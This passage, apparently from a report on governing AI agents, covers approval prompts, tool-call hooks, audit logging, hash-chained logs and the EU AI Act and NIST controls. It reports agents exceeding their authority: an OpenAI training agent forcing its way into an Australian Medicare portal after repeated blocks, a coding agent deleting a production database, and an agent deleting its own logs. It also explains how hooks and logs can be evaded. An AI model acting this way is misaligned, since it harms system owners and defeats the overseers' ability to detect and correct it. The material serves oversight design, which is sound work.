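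All this favours asking rarely, but that isn't enough, since testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. The content of the prompt may also matter. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual actions. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read a proposal when it describes something they care about.

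Approval is best suited to actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a disk, paying a bill or sending a confidential file. The approval prompt should state the consequence. "Permanently delete the disk that holds the production database" would have given PocketOS's founder a much better chance of stopping the deletion than a line of shell code. The harness can easily write such a sentence for a specific deletion tool, but for a shell command it would first have to determine what the command does. Approval should cover only the exact call the person saw, so that the model can't change the recipient afterwards.

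A period in which the user can undo an action, like the one Railway added for deletions, can remove the need to ask.

Automatic review can also fail. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had requested, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. In most of these cases, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

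### What a hook doesn't cover

A hook covers only the actions that the harness submits to it. The coding agent that kept working after its subscription ran out had written programs that called paid services directly. A check at `pre_tool_call` would have covered the command that started each program, but not the requests the program then made. Similarly, when the Cline attacker's package ran its own code during installation, the only tool call was the install command.

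The policy would have to judge such a command by its text, and a short command can start a very long program. The operating system and the network can restrict the program itself. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide to the toolkit, notes that the toolkit runs its checks in the software around the agent, not in the operating system. It adds that the toolkit's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers, which isolate them from other programs on the same machine.

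Vendors also depend on what each platform reports, because an outside program can't check an event it never receives. Gen, a security company, found that it could block an action on one platform but couldn't detect the same action on another, because the second platform never reported it. Gen has proposed a rival standard, so it has a reason to stress this problem.

The rules themselves can be wrong. Resilient Cyber warns that an incomplete list of forbidden actions may be worse than no hooks, because it gives people false confidence. It also reports that security researchers have found ways around the rules in a leading coding agent, and ways to turn hooks against the user. An agent can get past a sound rule by splitting a forbidden action into several permitted ones. In April 2026, Microsoft said that its toolkit judged each call separately and could not yet recognise a harmful sequence.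 The specification's snapshot can include earlier calls, so a policy can now take them into account, but someone still has to foresee the sequence and write a rule for it.

### Adoption and evidence by October 2026

A shared standard saves work only if agent developers build it in, and there is little sign yet that many have. Pillar is adopting OWASP's standard in its products, and Joch's developers say they have implemented every hook in the earlier document. The Agent Control Standard roadmap, in a copy of the project's code repository, schedules the first sample implementation for version 1 and support for denying and modifying calls in the Model Context Protocol itself for version 3.

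Microsoft's project has more named supporters. The makers of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, have endorsed it, and IBM, KPMG and the network security company Aviatrix tried it before its public release. The specification is still in public preview, so its details may change. Strands Agents, another framework, describes an adapter that connects it to Microsoft's toolkit in *Agent Governance Toolkit*. But Strands Agents has its own five verdicts, including "guide", which cancels a call and tells the model how to improve it. Forkast reports that OWASP, the US standards agency NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation are not formally coordinating their efforts.

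Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of either ACS. Microsoft ran an internal test with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 ordinary ones, and reported policy violations in 26.67% of cases when written instructions were the only protection. This supports the view that instructions aren't enough, but the test predates the specification and doesn't measure how well it works.

The closest outside evidence comes from the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, a research system that also checks every action before it runs. Resilient Cyber reports that compliance with the test policies rose from 48% to 93% with the checks in place. This result is encouraging for the general approach but doesn't show whether a company's own policy, written for Microsoft's or OWASP's hooks, would do as well.

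Many of the standard's supporters sell products in this market. Zenity and Pillar sell security for agents, and a Zenity employee writes Resilient Cyber. WitnessAI, which praised the standard in OWASP's announcement, is a vendor and a sponsor of the OWASP project. Microsoft's list of partners includes the security companies Zscaler, Obsidian Security and Aviatrix, and several firms that sell monitoring for AI systems. These companies know the problem well, but a common set of hooks would make their products easier to sell. Their endorsements contain no figures on attacks stopped or legitimate tasks interrupted.

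## The Medicare portal access: audit logs and the rules on keeping them

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got into non-public files on a statistics website run by the Australian government. OpenAI's staff found out in August, while searching old records after a different incident, and told the government in September. OpenAI, at least, had a record of the agent's actions all along, but an audit log is useful only if somebody reads it, works out what happened and tells the people affected.

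### A question about skin medicines

According to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked the model how much the government spends per head on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. This was an experimental model for internal use, and it did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had trouble finding the figures and turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme.

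The model ran commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model opened anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the following sequence from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

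| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team notes the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's security team finds the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has the flaw |
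| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

(Other reports date the access to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in the United States.)

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company would send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary inquiry. The officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney on 6 October. According to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing as far back as November 2025.

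That review had already found another case. On 1 October, OpenAI told the state of New South Wales that, also in June, an agent had entered a national parks application containing historical fire data (Xinhua, *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach*, 2026).

### Recording is not noticing

OpenAI must have recorded the June run in some detail, because two months later its staff could describe the commands and files involved. Much less is public about the government's records. Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

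The portal could have kept a log even if both statements are true, because a web server can write every request to a file that nobody opens. The agency's confirmation of the flaw on 15 September doesn't show that a log existed, since its staff could have confirmed the flaw by testing the portal, without any record of what the agent did there.

OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the portal access, and it started looking only because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Information Age reports that OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of old records at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, with some 7,000 processors running the models that read them. OpenAI is searching for signs such as unauthorised access to websites, changes to them and the use of sensitive credentials, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare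 hack probe*.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but the run contained a pattern that a program could look for. Albanese said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the portal repeatedly blocked the agent until it found a way round. An alert for when an agent is refused several times and then gets through by a different method would be more selective than an alert on every refusal, which would be useless because refusals are common in web research.

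OpenAI has also blocked live internet access in these research environments and now serves web pages from stored copies. An agent can't run commands on a government server through a stored copy, so this control doesn't depend on anyone noticing an attempt.

### Accounts that changed

The incident was harder to reconstruct than to find. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but in its statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. If Services Australia relied on the email, it had no reason to replace the credentials before the statement came out.

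The government's account of three other health and crime statistics sites also changed. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles first described the agents' dealings with them as "entirely normal". OpenAI later stated that the New South Wales crime statistics system had returned configuration details and operational logs, and that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. It added that it was unclear how much of the Victorian data should have been accessible. At the third site, run by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and the material they downloaded appeared to be public.

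These corrections don't mean that any log was missing. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs, too many to catch everything on a first pass. The complete record of one run can also be long and hard to interpret.

Outside observers still disagree about what to call the incident. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may have gone where the site sent it. That could explain how it got in without a password, but not the commands or the files written to the server, which OpenAI has since described. The exact requests and the server's replies would probably resolve the question, but neither side had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote on 25 September.

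### Four weeks to send an email

After finding the incident, OpenAI took another four weeks to report it. Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but its email was still wrong about the credentials. The case supports Kwon's current view that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

OpenAI also sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. Some of the delay was therefore on the government's side.

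OpenAI has since published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (16 September), which covers the public disclosure of unexpected model behaviour. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists the company's grounds for notifying affected organisations, which include possible bypassing of security controls and interference with an online service. By the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days, though it had found no such case in Australia.

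The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. If the deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, it won't start for incidents the company misses because it doesn't read its logs. A reporting rule would have shortened the four weeks between discovery and the email, but not the eight weeks before discovery unless it also required monitoring.

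### What to write down

A useful log entry lets an investigator work out what the agent did, on whose behalf, and why the harness allowed it. For the mail assistant's reply to Alice, an entry might look like this:

```
{
  "entry":     3,
  "time":      "2026-10-05T06:02:11Z",
  "run":       "r-5812",
  "agent":     "mail-assistant",
  "user":      "employee-17",
  "model":     "example-model-2.1",
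  "policy":    "mail-policy-12",
  "tool":      "send_message",
  "arguments": {"to": "alice@example.com",
                "subject": "Re: Thursday",
                "body": "Three is fine."},
  "verdict":   "allow",
  "response":  "sent, message 9131",
  "cost_usd":  0.012
}
```

The log entry records both the agent and the user because one assistant may serve a whole company. If the assistant logs in to the mail server through a shared account, the server's log shows only that account. The run number lets an investigator collect all the steps that led to one action.

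The log needs to include the model and policy versions because both change. To rerun a decision from June, an investigator needs June's policy and the inputs it was applied to, which the harness should save with the log entry.

An investigator can learn little from a tool's name without its arguments. In the Supabase demonstration, a log could have recorded both the harmless query for support tickets and the harmful query for the private table simply as calls to run SQL. The responses are just as important, because the response to the first query contained the stranger's instructions. An investigator who had only the calls would see the agent query a private table for no apparent reason.

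The harness should log refused calls as well, since a run of refusals may be the earliest sign of trouble. It should log each request before executing the call and add the response afterwards. If it waits until the call finishes and crashes before writing the entry, an email may have gone out with no record of the request. The cost field allows a running total, and the accounting agent's total would have been alarming within a minute.

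### Keeping the log away from the agent

The harness has to write these entries itself, because a model keeping its own log might omit a call or describe it wrongly. An account written after the event, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", is even less reliable.

The logs must also be kept in storage that the agent's access keys cannot open. An agent with a shell can delete any file that its user account can delete, and it might delete logs just to free disk space. The Codex agent in the unconfirmed $78,000 run reportedly deleted most of its logs.

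Running the harness and the agent's shell under one account on a developer's laptop is also risky, because the agent can read the harness's files, including the key the harness uses to write the log. A separate logging server reduces the danger if it accepts new entries but doesn't let the harness change or delete old ones. Someone who steals the key could still add false entries, but the true ones would remain.

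### A hash chain over three entries

The people who run the logging server, and anyone who breaks into it, can still alter the log. A hash chain makes many such changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length value. The same text always gives the same value, and for a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value.

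The logging program computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it. With h₀ as a fixed starting value and eₙ as entry n:

```
hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

h₁ = H(h₀,   list_messages)              = 7c1e
h₂ = H(7c1e, read_message, number 412)   = b093
h₃ = H(b093, send_message to Alice)      = 41da
```

(These hashes are invented and shortened. A SHA-256 hash has 64 characters when written in the usual way.)

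Suppose an intruder changes the second entry to show message 398 instead of 412. Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash will get something other than b093. If the intruder replaces the stored hash with the new one, the third entry's hash will no longer match, so they will have to recompute that as well. The hash function is public, so they can recompute every later hash in the same way, and the altered chain will then look valid.

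The remedy is to hold the latest hash somewhere else, such as with an outside auditor. The table shows what that adds.

| Change to the log | Chain alone | Chain, with 41da held outside |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the second entry | Detects it | Detects it |
| Edit it and recompute every later hash | Misses it | Detects it |
| Delete the second entry, leaving the rest | Detects it | Detects it |
| Delete the third entry | Misses it | Detects it |
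| Never record a call | Misses it | Misses it |
| Record a false entry from the start | Misses it | Misses it |

Deleting the latest log entries is the easiest attack, because the remaining entries still form a valid hash chain. Intruders also have a motive, since the latest entries are often the incriminating ones. If the logging program sends out its latest hash once a minute, an intruder can still delete up to a minute of entries undetected.

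Hashing can't reveal events that never entered the log, such as web requests made by a program that the agent started from its shell. The best check for these is a second log kept by someone else. The network's records would show the connection, and the server's would show the request. In the Medicare case, investigators could compare OpenAI's record of the run with whatever the portal's server recorded that morning and look into any entry that appeared in only one of them.

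### The log as a store of secrets

A complete log of the mail assistant contains a copy of every message the assistant has read. A coding agent's log may contain access keys from the files it opened. If OpenAI's record of the June run includes full responses, it includes the credentials the model retrieved. Logs can also leak, and the data that the crime statistics system returned to OpenAI's agent included operational logs.

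Logging less is safer but makes it harder to reconstruct what happened. If the mail assistant's log records recipients but not message text, an investigator can see that Alice received a reply but not that it revealed the company's top price. European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

A reasonable compromise is to divide the record. The harness replaces anything that looks like a key with a marker before writing an entry. It encrypts long responses, stores them separately, and puts only their hashes in the main log. Few people need access to the separate store, and the company can delete a response from it without breaking the chain, because the chain contains only the hash.

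However, hashing a short value on its own gives little protection, because anyone who suspects that an entry hides a phone number can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this if the company keeps the random value with the message and deletes both together.

How long a company keeps its logs limits how far back it can investigate. OpenAI found the June incident within two months, but its review goes back to November 2025. If it had deleted records after six months, by the time of the hearing it could have looked back only to April.

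### When the EU requires logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires any system the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, may require a different period in either case.

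These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

An agent's coverage depends on what it is used for, not on whether it has tools or runs in a loop. Annex III includes screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that summarises its user's mail would not. Some systems for listed uses are exempt if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not profile people.

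The Act's list of high-risk uses probably doesn't cover the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, the agent that ran up a $50,000 bill, or an agent that looks up spending on skin medicines. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market. Agents can do serious damage in jobs that the Act doesn't treat as high-risk, so an operator shouldn't skip logging just because the Act doesn't require it.

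The Act also leaves many logging details open for the systems it covers. Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and has no provisions on hash chains or separate storage. The Act is stronger on what should happen after recording, because Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system in use and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

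### Matching the controls to NIST's catalogue

American federal agencies choose their security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST also writes overlays, which select and adapt controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system. Its planned AI overlays include one for single-agent systems, IR 8605D.

The catalogue already has close equivalents for most of the controls on an agent. The matches in this table are not NIST's own.

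| Control on the agent | SP 800-53 control | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | AC-6, least privilege | Well, since AC-6 covers programs acting for a user |
| Parameter schema | SI-10, information input validation | Well, if the model's tool call counts as input |
| Cost cap | SC-5, denial-of-service protection | Partly |
| Audit log | AU-2, event logging; AU-9, protection of audit information | Well |

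An allow-list also resembles CM-7, least functionality, which requires an organisation to switch off functions a system doesn't need. Removing the mail assistant's send function satisfies CM-7, but AC-6 also requires a key that can't send mail.

AU-2 covers which events to log, so an organisation could satisfy it and still take eight weeks to notice a break-in. Separate controls cover reviewing the records (AU-6) and reporting incidents (IR-6). AU-9 has optional additions for storing logs on a separate system and protecting them with cryptography, and both suit an agent with shell access.

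The cost cap is the weakest match. SC-5 is meant to keep a service available when someone overloads it, so a company could comply by adding servers, which would increase a runaway agent's bill.
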